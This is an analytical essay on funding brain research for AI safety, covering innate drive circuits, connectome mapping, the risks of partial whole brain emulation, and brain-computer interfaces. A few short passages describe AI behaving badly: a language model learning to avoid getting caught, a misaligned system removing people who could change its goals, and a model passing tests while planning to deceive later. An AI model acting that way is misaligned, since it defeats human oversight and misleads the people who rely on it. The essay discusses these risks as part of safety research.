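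They also locate motivation in these circuits. By stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents, experimenters have produced thirst, itching, nausea and the effects of social isolation. Doctors have caused despair, shame and extreme generosity in patients by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus. Chen and Macosko therefore suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because it lacks the many competing drives that evolution gave animals.

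The cell counts fit Byrnes's theory well. If the steering subsystem contains hundreds of specialised innate circuits, it should need many kinds of cell, and it has them. But variety does not show what the circuits are for. The retina also contains dozens of cell types, and they process images rather than set goals. Many of the types in the brainstem may likewise control breathing or swallowing and have little to do with how an animal feels about others. The highly varied regions also don't match Byrnes's steering subsystem exactly. Chen and Macosko count the thalamus as highly varied, whereas Byrnes put it with the learning algorithms in 2023.

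Similar cell types also don't prove that the cortex starts out empty, because evolution could in principle have built in knowledge by connecting the same kinds of cell differently in different places. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject his view of the cortex, though he says that some computational neuroscientists, such as Randall O'Reilly, share it. If Pinker is right, some of what makes people sociable may be innate and located in the cortex. A map of the hypothalamus would then miss it, and a map of the cortex would contain innate knowledge as well as the mapped animal's memories.

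A funder also should not count Chen and Macosko as an independent second opinion. In their paper, they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and helping them write about it, and they also thank Marblestone. The atlases are independent evidence, but the interpretation comes from the same small group of people who want the research done. The paper also had not been peer reviewed when they posted it in February 2026.

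### Would better drives also make AI more capable?

Marblestone thinks the steering subsystem may also be why brains learn so well. He says AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but usually train their systems on simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have given the brain many specialised objectives, each for a different area and some active only at certain ages. Together they would work like a school curriculum. For instance, a baby who finds faces and voices rewarding will get a lot of practice with the material she needs to learn language.

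Songbirds show how much such a signal can do. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, so it performs the song without revising it. An engineer might well copy this arrangement to build a robot that teaches itself a skill.

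If Marblestone is right, research on drives is not as safe as Byrnes's argument suggests. A company could use knowledge of the steering circuits to design training that needed less data, without caring whether the resulting AI was kind. The research would still be useful for safety, but a funder could no longer assume that capabilities research depends almost entirely on the cortex.

Byrnes argues, in a reply that Marblestone passed on to Patel, that an AI system needs far fewer drives to be intelligent than to be ethical. Curiosity and a few others might be enough for intelligence, and language models have learned language without the instinct for eye contact that helps babies learn it. If so, most of the detail in the steering subsystem would matter for alignment but not for building a powerful system.

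The reply shows that companies may not need most human drives, but they might still benefit from them. On the other hand, Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and there is little evidence for it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses the popular example that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars have taken 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters questioned this example, and one replied that the learner has already spent years watching traffic, on roads designed for human drivers. The human advantage could come mostly from that experience rather than from better rewards.

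The capability risk probably varies by drive. Curiosity and play exist largely to help animals learn, so they are the drives a company would most like to copy. The circuits that make a mouse look after its young seem less useful for writing software or designing chips. A safety funder could reasonably prefer projects on parenting or reactions to another animal's distress, even if projects on exploration were easier to run. This might change if companies came to share Marblestone's view. He told Patel that AI laboratories had shown little interest when he approached them seven or eight years earlier, but he was now hearing rumours of new connectomics companies.

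### Can a mapping project avoid the cortex?

The tools for mapping the brain's drives will work on any part of the brain, even if a funder pays only for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The same microscopes, labels and tracing software can follow neurons through the cortex. E11 Bio ran the pilot study of its barcoding method in the hippocampus, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem.

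The drives are also hard to study in isolation. If Byrnes's theory is correct, a person's concern for a friend depends on innate circuits, the concept of a friend, and the thought assessor that connects them. Byrnes expects the assessors to be mainly in and around the striatum, inside the learning subsystem. So a team that mapped only the steering subsystem would find the circuit for a friendly response but not how the brain comes to apply it to friends. To learn that, the team would have to study part of the learning subsystem, which Byrnes would like to happen later.

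Marblestone wants to map the complete brains of mice and several other mammals, as in the five-brain proposal, but only the steering subsystem of a human brain. He would leave out the human cortex to save money, and this would also reduce spillover. He hopes to lower the cost of a mouse connectome to between $10 million and $30 million. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger, so mapping all of it at the same rate would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. If the steering subsystem makes up less than a tenth of the brain, as Byrnes estimates, mapping that part would cost less than $1 billion to $3 billion.

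Byrnes does not think mapping whole brains is a serious problem, because he expects the cortical part of the map to be of little use to AI developers. Companies can already get cortical data, and refusing to fund work on the hypothalamus would not change that. An existing dataset covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 500 million synapses and recordings of activity from more than 70,000 neurons. But cheaper tools could lead to many more cortical maps, so funding tools relies much more on Byrnes's claim about the cortex than funding a single map of the hypothalamus does.

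### From a wiring map to a human motive

Researchers have had a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and still cannot simulate the worm faithfully from it. Byrnes accepts that a connectome is not enough. It leaves out much of what goes on inside and around neurons, such as which genes are active and which receptors each cell carries. He expects researchers who have a connectome to still need much interpretation and further experiments.

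This is a bigger problem for the steering subsystem than for the cortex. Many steering cells release neuropeptides, small proteins that can affect cells the releasing cell has no synapse with. Chen and Macosko report that the atlases revealed dozens of neuropeptide systems, which often begin in steering cells and reach receptors throughout the brain. A map of synapses alone would not show these signals in the region Byrnes most wants to understand. Connections there can also change during life. Puberty, body fat and social rank alter the strength of an animal's drives, so even an innate circuit will partly reflect the animal's history.

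Better labelling would help. E11 Bio's light-microscope method lets researchers identify molecules at each synapse, and Marblestone calls the result a "molecularly annotated connectome". He acknowledges that even this kind of connectome does not show how a circuit behaves. He suggests recording activity in some brains and training a model to predict the activity from the wiring.

Neuroscientists have learned a lot about social drives without complete maps. According to Marblestone's Asterisk essay, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that produce something like loneliness when a mouse is isolated, driving it to seek company. David Anderson's group at Caltech found a different circuit that combines sexual drive with social contact to control mating. A map could show what else connects to these circuits and suggest where to look next. But experimenters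 would still have to change the cells' activity and see how the animal's behaviour changed, so a grant for mapping alone would cover only part of the work.

Even a well-understood mouse circuit may not tell us much about people. Byrnes notes that researchers have been equally successful at finding small groups of cells for aggression and for parenting in the rodent hypothalamus, and he fully expects humans to have similar cell groups. However, he also has serious concerns that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. Both could be true, since people and mice could have the same sort of cell groups but different drives. An AI developer would be interested in the drives themselves, and a mouse's desire for company may not include caring how its companions feel.

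Chen and Macosko's theory adds to this worry. They argue that the steering subsystem holds innate solutions to the problems of a particular way of life, and that evolution has continued to produce new cell types even in old regions such as the midbrain. The more closely such circuits fit the life of a mouse, the less we can infer from them about humans. Marblestone's plan to compare several species might not solve this, because the distinctive features of human morality may lie outside the circuits that mammals share.

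Byrnes would prefer human data, and with a map of the human steering subsystem, researchers wouldn't have to guess from animals. But the best methods are hardest to use on people. E11 Bio's barcodes require researchers to inject viruses into a living brain, so a human map would need some other way of labelling cells. Researchers also can't freely switch human circuits on and off the way they can in mice. They would have to combine a map of a dead donor's brain with animal experiments and occasional observations from patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

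### If AGI comes from language models

All of this assumes that AGI will work somewhat like a brain. Byrnes has in mind model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and learns from rewards. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone concedes that if large enough language models can become AGI without this, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety. Even if AGI does work like a brain, he warns, knowing how drives work in people might not be enough to control a superintelligence.

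Byrnes similarly concedes in *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1* that his work may not be so useful if AGI takes another form, but he argues that researchers should have a contingency plan for every plausible path to AGI. This is a good argument for funding some of the work, but it doesn't settle how much, because people who study language models are also preparing for a plausible path.

Byrnes expects AGI to come from brain-like systems. In his January 2026 revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argued that language models were nowhere near able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He believes they get most of their ability from imitating people, and that a different kind of system will go further. He guesses superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come earlier or later than that.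 Marblestone is less sure and told Patel he had no strong reason to say language models could not become AGI.

Byrnes's work on drives may apply only partly to language models. One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that many of his questions apply to these models because developers also train them with rewards. In some cases, though, the rewards come from a second language model, which compares an answer with a written set of principles. That second model already has a concept of honesty, so its developers don't need a thought assessor to connect a crude instinct to a learned idea. One of the most interesting parts of Byrnes's theory would therefore be much less useful to them.

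A language model could learn to avoid getting caught misbehaving. If neuroscientists discovered how some people come to dislike lying even when nobody will find out, the principle might be useful for language models too. But it would have to be general enough to apply to a system with no hypothalamus, and a wiring map of the brain would be at most an early step towards finding it.

If language models reach AGI without any help from neuroscience, a map of the steering subsystem will probably do little for either safety or capabilities. The funder will have wasted the money but not made AI more dangerous. The spillover Byrnes worries about would occur mainly if AGI is brain-like, which is also when his research would be most valuable. Doubts that AGI will be brain-like are therefore a reason to fund the work less, but they don't make drives riskier to study than the cortex.

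## Does partial progress towards brain emulation do more harm than good?

Byrnes argues that maps of the brain's innate circuits would not help AI companies much. That argument mostly does not apply to emulating a whole person, which requires reproducing the cortex and how the brain learns, as well as what drives it. Some people who worry about AI still hope that emulation will arrive before AGI, while others think that pursuing it would increase the danger.

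### Why some people want emulation first

An emulated person would start with human values, so nobody would have to work out how to specify them. She might also think faster than anyone with a biological brain, and her colleagues could copy her to make a whole team of alignment researchers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against emulation research but accepts these advantages. A true emulation could make itself more intelligent and might have a good chance of ending the danger from misaligned AGI, though it could also damage its own values along the way or be corrupted by power. The post argues that AGI is dangerous enough to make those risks worth taking.

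In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon did not consider emulation a stable end state, but thought it might help people build safe AI. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that simpler animals would be emulated first, which would give society some warning.

Other people doubt that even a complete emulation would be so valuable. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects enhanced emulations to hold enormous power over everyone else, and notes that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, another 2026 post, calls the safety case weak. It estimates that one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run at up to five times the speed of a living brain, or $4,000 to $16,000 per hour of the person's thinking at top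 speed. The author worked out these rough figures with a lot of help from the language model Claude. If they are roughly right, emulated researchers would make sense only for work in which trust matters far more than cost.

The worry about the route to emulation predates both posts. Byrnes cites the report from the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, as an example of the traditional view that emulation before AGI would be desirable but is unrealistic. The reasoning is that researchers would probably have to understand how a brain learns in order to emulate it, and somebody would then use that knowledge to build a brain-like AGI before the emulation was ready. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised the same concern about "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying any particular person. Such a system might learn as well as a human without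 caring about anyone.

### The argument from partial success

The LessWrong post turns this worry into a general argument against emulation research:

1. A human emulation needs many components, including the wiring, accurate models of many kinds of cell, and the slow changes by which neurons learn.
2. Some of these are much harder to measure or model than others, so researchers will solve them one at a time over many years.
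3. Long before they can emulate a person, they will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent. This is partial brain emulation, and the author counts even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or the tools for making one.
4. AI developers can use an incomplete set of components, because they don't need the result to be human. They can train artificial parts to do the rest.
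5. The research is therefore harmful until it is almost complete, and it will probably stop before then.

The author puts the harmful range at between 5% and 95% of the problems solved. These figures are not measurements, and the author claims no expertise in neuroscience and describes the opinions as mostly recent. The argument doesn't depend on neuroscience having helped AI in the past. The author thinks it has helped little so far, because neuroscientists haven't got far enough to produce anything worth using. The argument is therefore compatible with Gershman's doubts about the historical record, but the record can't do much to confirm it.

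To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an emulation needs ten components, and each one solved does 3 points of harm by speeding up AI. Solving nine is then worth −27, while solving all ten completes the emulation and is worth +100 overall. If a project has an independent 80% chance of solving each component, it has about an 11% chance of solving all ten. The expected gain is about 11 points and the expected harm from partial progress is about 21, so the project should not go ahead. If the chance for each component is 90%, the expected gain rises to 35 and the expected harm falls to 17, which makes the project worthwhile. The break-even chance is about 85% per component.

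Nobody knows the real odds this accurately. The example also makes every component equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. But it shows a problem for anyone making small grants. A grant of $100,000 pays for part of one component, so it adds to the harm even if nobody funds the other nine.

The curve leaves out any benefits from partial progress. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience needed for emulation might be useful much earlier, for instance through brain-computer interfaces, and expresses doubt that it would do much to produce human-like AI. If each component also did 3 points of good, the first nine would do no net harm in the example, and the project would be worth attempting whatever its chance of success.

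### What emulations exist in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both give the right outputs, but a simulation can use any method, while an emulation must work through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons says that large language models are in a sense brain simulators. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her would have the memory, or would report that it didn't. The difference matters for safety because people would trust an emulated person to behave well in new situations only if she had the same reasons for behaving well as before.

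*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* claims that neuroscientists are collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, but nobody has yet emulated one faithfully. The table combines Zanichelli and colleagues' findings with the description of the worm in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

| Animal | Data | What the models reproduce |
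|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | About ten wiring diagrams; recordings from roughly half the neurons | Basic movement in a simulated body, but not the behaviour of a particular worm |
| Zebrafish larva | Recordings covering about 80% of the brain; wiring diagrams still in progress | Control of eye position, and the reflex of swimming with a moving background |
| Adult fruit fly | Complete wiring diagrams | Which neurons respond during feeding and grooming |
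| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed models of patches of cortex, with wiring partly inferred by algorithm |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Nothing recognisable as a person; large simulations test whether the computers can cope |

Most of these models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't learn or form new memories. If the ability to learn is what would make a partial emulation dangerous, the field has made little progress so far towards building a dangerous one.

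#### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to emulate human brains, seemed for a few days to have jumped ahead in brain emulation. It released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate pieces of banana. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

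Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The team connected a simplified 2024 model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to an existing model of its body. When the body touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. For instance, one of these makes the fly go forward, and two others steer it. The body moves, its senses change, and the cycle repeats.

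The legs are moved by separate controllers, not by the brain model, and programmers had already trained those controllers to imitate real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an independent critique, points out that a living fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into steps, and that Eon's model includes none of them. Three simple rules could have produced much the same video: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk. The brain model may be doing something more interesting than that, but we can't tell from the video. Eon admits that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat decorative", and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

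In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington made a similar point, showing that lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful brain. They used a network based on the worm's wiring diagram to control a virtual fly, and trained the connections between the worm's brain and the fly's body with reinforcement learning. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. One of the journal's reviewers asked them to repeat the experiment with shuffled or random wiring to find out whether the worm's brain contributed anything. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits might supply a useful rhythm. The experiment didn't replicate Eon's, which didn't train its links in this way.

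Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. Outsiders should probably write the tests, because the field is so small. Philip Shiu, for example, led the work on the 2024 brain model, worked on Eon's fly and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.

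#### Has any AI system used an emulation?

The fly's wiring diagram has been public since 2024, so AI developers have had time to try it, but there is little sign that they have gained anything from it. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* mentions Chinese researchers who turned the diagram into a neural network and trained it to control a virtual fly, but links only to social media posts about the work. Even if the account is accurate, it is little evidence that the diagram can improve commercial models.

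So far, companies have only shown interest. The LessWrong post mentions Flourish and says that a second group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and a similar amount of money. Both would presumably welcome better brain models from emulation researchers. A partial emulation could therefore plausibly lead to more powerful AI, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

### Could an emulation project avoid helping AI developers?

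Researchers could shorten the dangerous period by using machine learning to estimate what they can't measure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which researchers would learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, then use this to predict how neurons behave in larger brains, where they can't record every cell. This might work for some properties, since an experiment on mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

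The LessWrong author objects that training makes it easier to find a part that works than to find the part a human brain uses. The result might behave like a particular person for thirty seconds, then become less like her as its artificial learning methods took over. The project would also have shown AI developers how to turn an incomplete brain model into something more capable and less human. The virtual flies support the objection's first claim, about trained parts. Eon's fly looks alive largely because of its trained controllers, and the sphinx walked with the wrong animal's brain. An emulated person with trained parts could likewise pass many tests without being the person she seemed to be.

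Other people suggest emulating only the brain's fast electrical signals and leaving out the slower chemistry by which neurons change. AI companies would then learn nothing about how brains learn. But the emulated person couldn't form new memories or concepts, so she couldn't do research. The LessWrong author expects her to be about as useful as a current language model.

Adding the slow chemistry back only approximately wouldn't be good enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas common antidepressants alter emotional processing and sleep loss badly impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore stay coherent but change as a person does after years of taking a drug. That would be a serious fault if the person was emulated for her values.

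In principle, a team could copy a brain without trying to understand it, and disband without publishing anything if the copy failed. A scanner that recorded every atom would make this possible. Without one, researchers need to know which details they can leave out. A commenter who mostly agrees with the LessWrong post considers it impractical to emulate a brain without understanding it. The commenter says the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of a chip quickly enough to play Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time. And any tool that could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex for an AI company.

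#### A secret project

A project could avoid the harms of partial progress by keeping its discoveries secret. The LessWrong author thinks this is very unlikely to work, and the size of the job is a good reason to agree. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites an estimate that imaging a single mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year, with a faster method, would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A secret project would have to hire several times that number and keep them from taking what they learned to another employer.

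Secrecy would also cut the team off from outside critics, who might notice that its emulation was unfaithful. And news of a partial success would encourage competitors even if they had none of the details.

### Lo-fi emulation

A lo-fi emulation, trained on a person's behaviour and limited brain data, avoids many of these problems because it needs neither a connectome nor a theory of how neurons learn. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects early progress to come from roughly this direction, with models that imitate a person for a short, fixed time. Many of these imitations could each answer a small part of a difficult question and pass the answer on.

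The LessWrong author reasonably asks how a thirty-second human would be better than a modern AI system, which can already work for longer than that. The hope is that the imitation would judge things as a decent person does. But as in the diary example, a model that has learned a person's answers may go wrong in situations unlike those in its training data. None of the experiments described earlier showed that adding brain recordings makes a language model's values more reliable.

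The spillover should be small for the same reason. Language models can already apply existing knowledge, so the commenter who raised the example of Pong would worry about a lo-fi emulation only if it could make new discoveries. A lo-fi emulation that could do original research for weeks would be a new kind of powerful AI, and its builders could no longer assume it was safe because it began as an imitation of someone.

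### Does it matter which parts come first?

The same commenter accepts the post's main conclusion that an organisation trying to create a true human emulation would probably do more harm than good, but disagrees with judging all progress towards emulation by the same standard. The commenter would rather consider what each project enables and what people could learn from it, and is enthusiastic about some connectomics projects for much the same reasons as Byrnes.

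The LessWrong post says little about a project that only maps connections, as its author admits. It avoids having to decide which research is dangerous by considering a project that succeeds, and argues that a team that emulates a person must have had powerful partial emulations some time before. That seems right, but most of the harm in the argument comes from projects that fail, and a failed project may have solved only the components that are useless to AI companies.

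So the order of the research matters a lot. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the work into scanning, which records the state of one particular brain, and "functionalization", which finds the rules for how neurons respond and change. Each new person would need a new scan, but the rules would be much the same in everybody. As Byrnes argued about maps of the cortex, an AI company would gain much less from knowing what one brain has learned than from knowing how brains learn. If researchers scanned first and left the rules for learning until last, the curve in the illustration would stay close to zero for most of its length and drop near the end.

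Recent progress lends some support to this order. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. They expect mapping to reach ever larger brains, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Recording every neuron in a living mammal faces physical limits that may last much longer.

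Byrnes argued in 2023 that storing complete human connectomes in advance could let emulation arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AGI. As soon as anyone understood the brain's learning methods, researchers could apply them to a brain they had already scanned. With good secrecy and some luck, emulations might then exist for a few years before brain-like AGI did. The LessWrong author similarly concedes that racing to complete an emulation could be worthwhile if Flourish or another company had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet finished building an AGI, because the emulation project would then have little left to reveal.

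Byrnes also gives reasons why the emulation might still be years late. An AI company could replace the parts of the brain it didn't understand with artificial ones, but an emulation project would have to wait until it understood them. The scan might lack something essential, such as information that neurons store through their genes. An adult's brain has also spent decades learning to control a particular body, and might not adapt well to life without it. Stored connectomes are better seen as a way to keep emulation possible than as a way to achieve it first.

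Even this plan requires restraint from people who want to emulate brains. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend developing general models of neurons in worms, fish and flies while other teams scale up the mapping of mammal brains. They don't discuss whether AI companies might use those models. On the LessWrong author's reading, Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation doesn't require it to learn, so the early models might leave out the most dangerous component. A funder could support the mapping without funding the experiments on how neurons change.

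#### Starting with small animals

Another commenter thinks small animals make emulation safer than other routes to powerful AI. Researchers can test whether a virtual mouse behaves like a mouse, whereas nobody can easily check whether a superintelligent AI is aligned. The commenter is also confident that an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent, however long it ran. The LessWrong author replies that the danger is somebody else taking the emulation, multiplying the size of its cortex and training the result to be useful, without any of the original team's caution.

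The commenter also argues that a leak would hardly matter because AI companies are doing very well without emulations, and that if governments banned AGI research, emulation would be the safest thing to fund next. The LessWrong author answers that supporters are being inconsistent, since they want an emulated person because she could do something that AI still can't, such as rapidly improving her own mind. If so, that ability must exist in a computer before the project finishes, and an AI company could copy it from there.

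A ban would also make leaks more damaging. While companies are racing to build AGI by other methods, a new idea from emulation research may make little difference, but the first human emulation would probably arrive too late to help. A long ban would give researchers the time they need, but a leaked discovery about how brains learn could then let somebody build AGI despite the ban.

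## Do brain-computer interfaces and human enhancement carry the same risk?

Makers of a brain-computer interface (BCI) mostly don't have to find out how brains learn, as an emulation project does. To let a paralysed man move a cursor, their software only needs to work out which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements, and an AI company would gain little from that. Algorithms are a smaller worry with interfaces than the brain data the devices might collect, what enhanced people would choose to work on, and who else could use a device to influence its owner.

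### What an interface is supposed to add

When people rate a model's answers, the ratings don't show how strongly they felt. The BCI reward signal suggested at the 2023 workshop might add this information. But niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, doubts that the brain stores ultimate values separately from habits and short-term plans, so the signal might mix all three.

Researchers could test a crude version now. In the discussion below *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, one commenter suggested recording disgust or fear with an EEG headset or a watch that measures skin response. The commenter thought a rough signal from many people might be more trustworthy than feedback from other AI models. The signal would also have to improve on asking people directly, since someone can feel disgust at a harmless food.

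BCIs might also help people supervise AI. With a fast enough connection, someone could follow a system's reasoning as it happens and notice if it tried to hide something. niplav also imagines people making the long-term plans, where misaligned goals are most likely to appear, and leaving only short tasks to the AI. Finally, BCIs might improve thinking itself, as writing and computers did.

### How much can an implant record?

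All of this except the crude signals would need a lot of information from the brain. For decades the standard research implant has been the Utah array, a grid of 100 electrodes that surgeons insert into the cortex. Patel et al. (2022) note that in most studies, its signals weakened and some of its electrodes stopped working within months to a year.

Newer implants vary widely. The table's counts for Neuralink and Synchron come from Mehta's *Neuralink Has 1,024 Electrodes and 21 Patients* (2026), those for Paradromics from Live in the Future, the website that published Mehta's article, and those for Precision from a Precision Neuroscience press release (2026).

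| Implant | Electrodes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Utah array | 100 | In the cortex |
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | On threads in the motor cortex, which controls movement |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | On microwires in the motor cortex |
| Precision Layer 7 | 4,096 in one demonstration | On a thin film on the brain's surface |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | In a blood vessel |

Neuralink's implant records about 1,000 of the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain, or one in every 100 million, if each electrode records about one neuron, as one of the workshop's organisers assumed. The electrodes are also in the wrong place for most alignment purposes. They record from the motor cortex, whose activity can show where someone wants to move a cursor, but probably not whether she approves of what an AI system is doing.

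Adding electrodes does more damage to the brain. An implant's "butcher number" is the number of neurons it destroys for each one it records. The organiser put this at about 200 for the Utah array and 2.5 for Neuropixels, a much finer probe with limited use in people. Even at 2.5, recording two-sevenths of a brain's neurons would kill all the others. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) assumes that a safe method should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume.

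The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, starting from 10,000 neurons in 2023, electrodes could cover a whole mouse brain (100 million neurons) after about 13 doublings, in about 2120, and a human brain (100 billion) after about 23, in about 2195. The organiser used the same doubling time but got the arithmetic wrong, arriving at 2030 and 2104. Ultrasound would avoid most of the damage that electrodes cause, but it normally blurs anything smaller than about 100 micrometres. In a mouse's visual cortex, a cube that wide holds about 120 neurons.

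Paradromics says that in tests on sheep its implant extracted 200 bits a second, about five times the rate of human speech. This measures what the electrodes pick up, and a person might be able to communicate far less through them. The highest rate Mineault and colleagues found in people was about 13 bits a second.

### Would faster interaction make AI safer?

niplav's main objection would remain even if engineers solved the bandwidth problem. Someone with a keyboard can already rate answers and examine a model, so an interface would only let her do the same things faster. If it doubles her speed and the AI system then becomes twice as fast or capable, she is back where she started. Suppose the amount of AI work that needs checking doubles every *T* months. An interface that makes people *g* times faster then gains them *T* × log₂ *g* months. With a doubling time of six months, doubling their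 speed gains six months, and making them eight times faster gains a year and a half.

A year and a half could be very valuable, so this alone is not a reason to dismiss interfaces. But niplav also expects that once AI is better than people at most of a task, including a person will slow the work down, and developers who leave people out will get ahead. A misaligned system would also have a reason to remove anyone who could change its goals. "Merging" with AI would therefore help only if the AI was already aligned or did not single-mindedly maximise something.

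This is a good argument against merging, but it is weaker against using brain signals in training. A signal that captured something people cannot put into words would add information as well as speed, and developers could use it before a system was powerful enough to resist. Nobody has shown that such a signal would improve a model's values, and the attempt described earlier to fine-tune language models on brain scans of moral decisions showed no benefit.

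A sceptical reply to *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* rejects the idea that alignment is hard because AI models would struggle to understand human values. A system could predict exactly what people want and still pursue something else. If that is the real difficulty, better data on human values will help only if training also makes the system pursue those values.

niplav ended up somewhat more favourable to BCI research than before, and guessed that its expected value for alignment was about 1.5 times the earlier estimate. That was still well below the value of interpretability research. niplav is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, and did not put much thought into the number.

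Cvitkovic takes a stronger position in *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*. He argues, among other things, that to know whether a model is doing something humans do, such as lying, researchers need a definition of it, and that the best way to check the definition is to test it on people. One reader replied that developers could instead define deception by its effects, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and then look for whatever inside the model produces this behaviour and change it. A model might give false answers because it is lying, or because the conversation has led it to play a character who gets things wrong. A definition based on human lying might miss the second case, although both mislead the user.

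The reply is persuasive for behaviour that researchers can observe, but less persuasive for a model that passes every test and plans to deceive people later, because researchers would have no false answers to trace. A definition of intent that had been tested on human brains might help in that case, but only if models represent intentions in a similar way.

Another reader was interested in Cvitkovic's approach but argued that it needs theories of how people make decisions as well as better tools and more data. This seems right, but such theories would make the research riskier, because a theory that explained how the brain reaches decisions would be much more useful to AI companies than software that moves a cursor.

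### Brain data and the number of AI developers

In 2024, Michael Bain and Allan McCay proposed the "neural democratisation of AI", which depends on developers learning from brain data how to build powerful models more cheaply. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about single neurons and about cognition, but much less about how the brain organises neurons to produce cognition. As people begin to use neurotechnology for gaming, wellness and workplace safety as well as medicine, data from its sensors could help fill that gap.

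There is little evidence for this. The brain-wave experiment that McCay cites added a signal to an existing kind of model, so it is weak evidence about whether brain data will reveal a more efficient design. Better evidence may not come soon. Neuralink had only 21 patients in April 2026, though its founder, Elon Musk, promised "high-volume production" of its implants in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. EEG headsets could be used by far more people, but they cannot distinguish activity much less than a centimetre apart.

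Bain and McCay recognise that the brain may owe its abilities partly to its size. The brain has about a thousand trillion connections, a thousand times more than the largest artificial networks had when the two were writing. If AI needs to be that large, only very rich companies will be able to build it. Those companies could also buy any small rival that found a cheaper method.

Even if brain data proves valuable, it might not spread power. A company with a million headset users would probably keep their recordings to itself, as search companies do with their search records, and this could give it an advantage that smaller developers could not match. But if Bain and McCay are right that more companies will build powerful AI, each company will at least have less power to lobby against regulation.

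A safety funder could limit this kind of spillover by paying for small studies that each address one question and by forbidding grantees to reuse the recordings to train general-purpose models.

### Who would benefit from enhancement?

An enhanced scientist can work on making AI more powerful as easily as on making it safe. Suppose again that AGI is ten years away and a method for making it safe is twelve years away. If everyone works twice as fast, AGI arrives in five years and the method in six. The method still comes too late, but by one year instead of two, and governments have five years to prepare instead of ten. niplav says that widespread enhancement of intelligence alone would be "net-zero in expectation", which may be a little optimistic if laws take as long to pass as before. If safety researchers alone become 25% faster, they finish in 9.6 years, shortly before AGI arrives.

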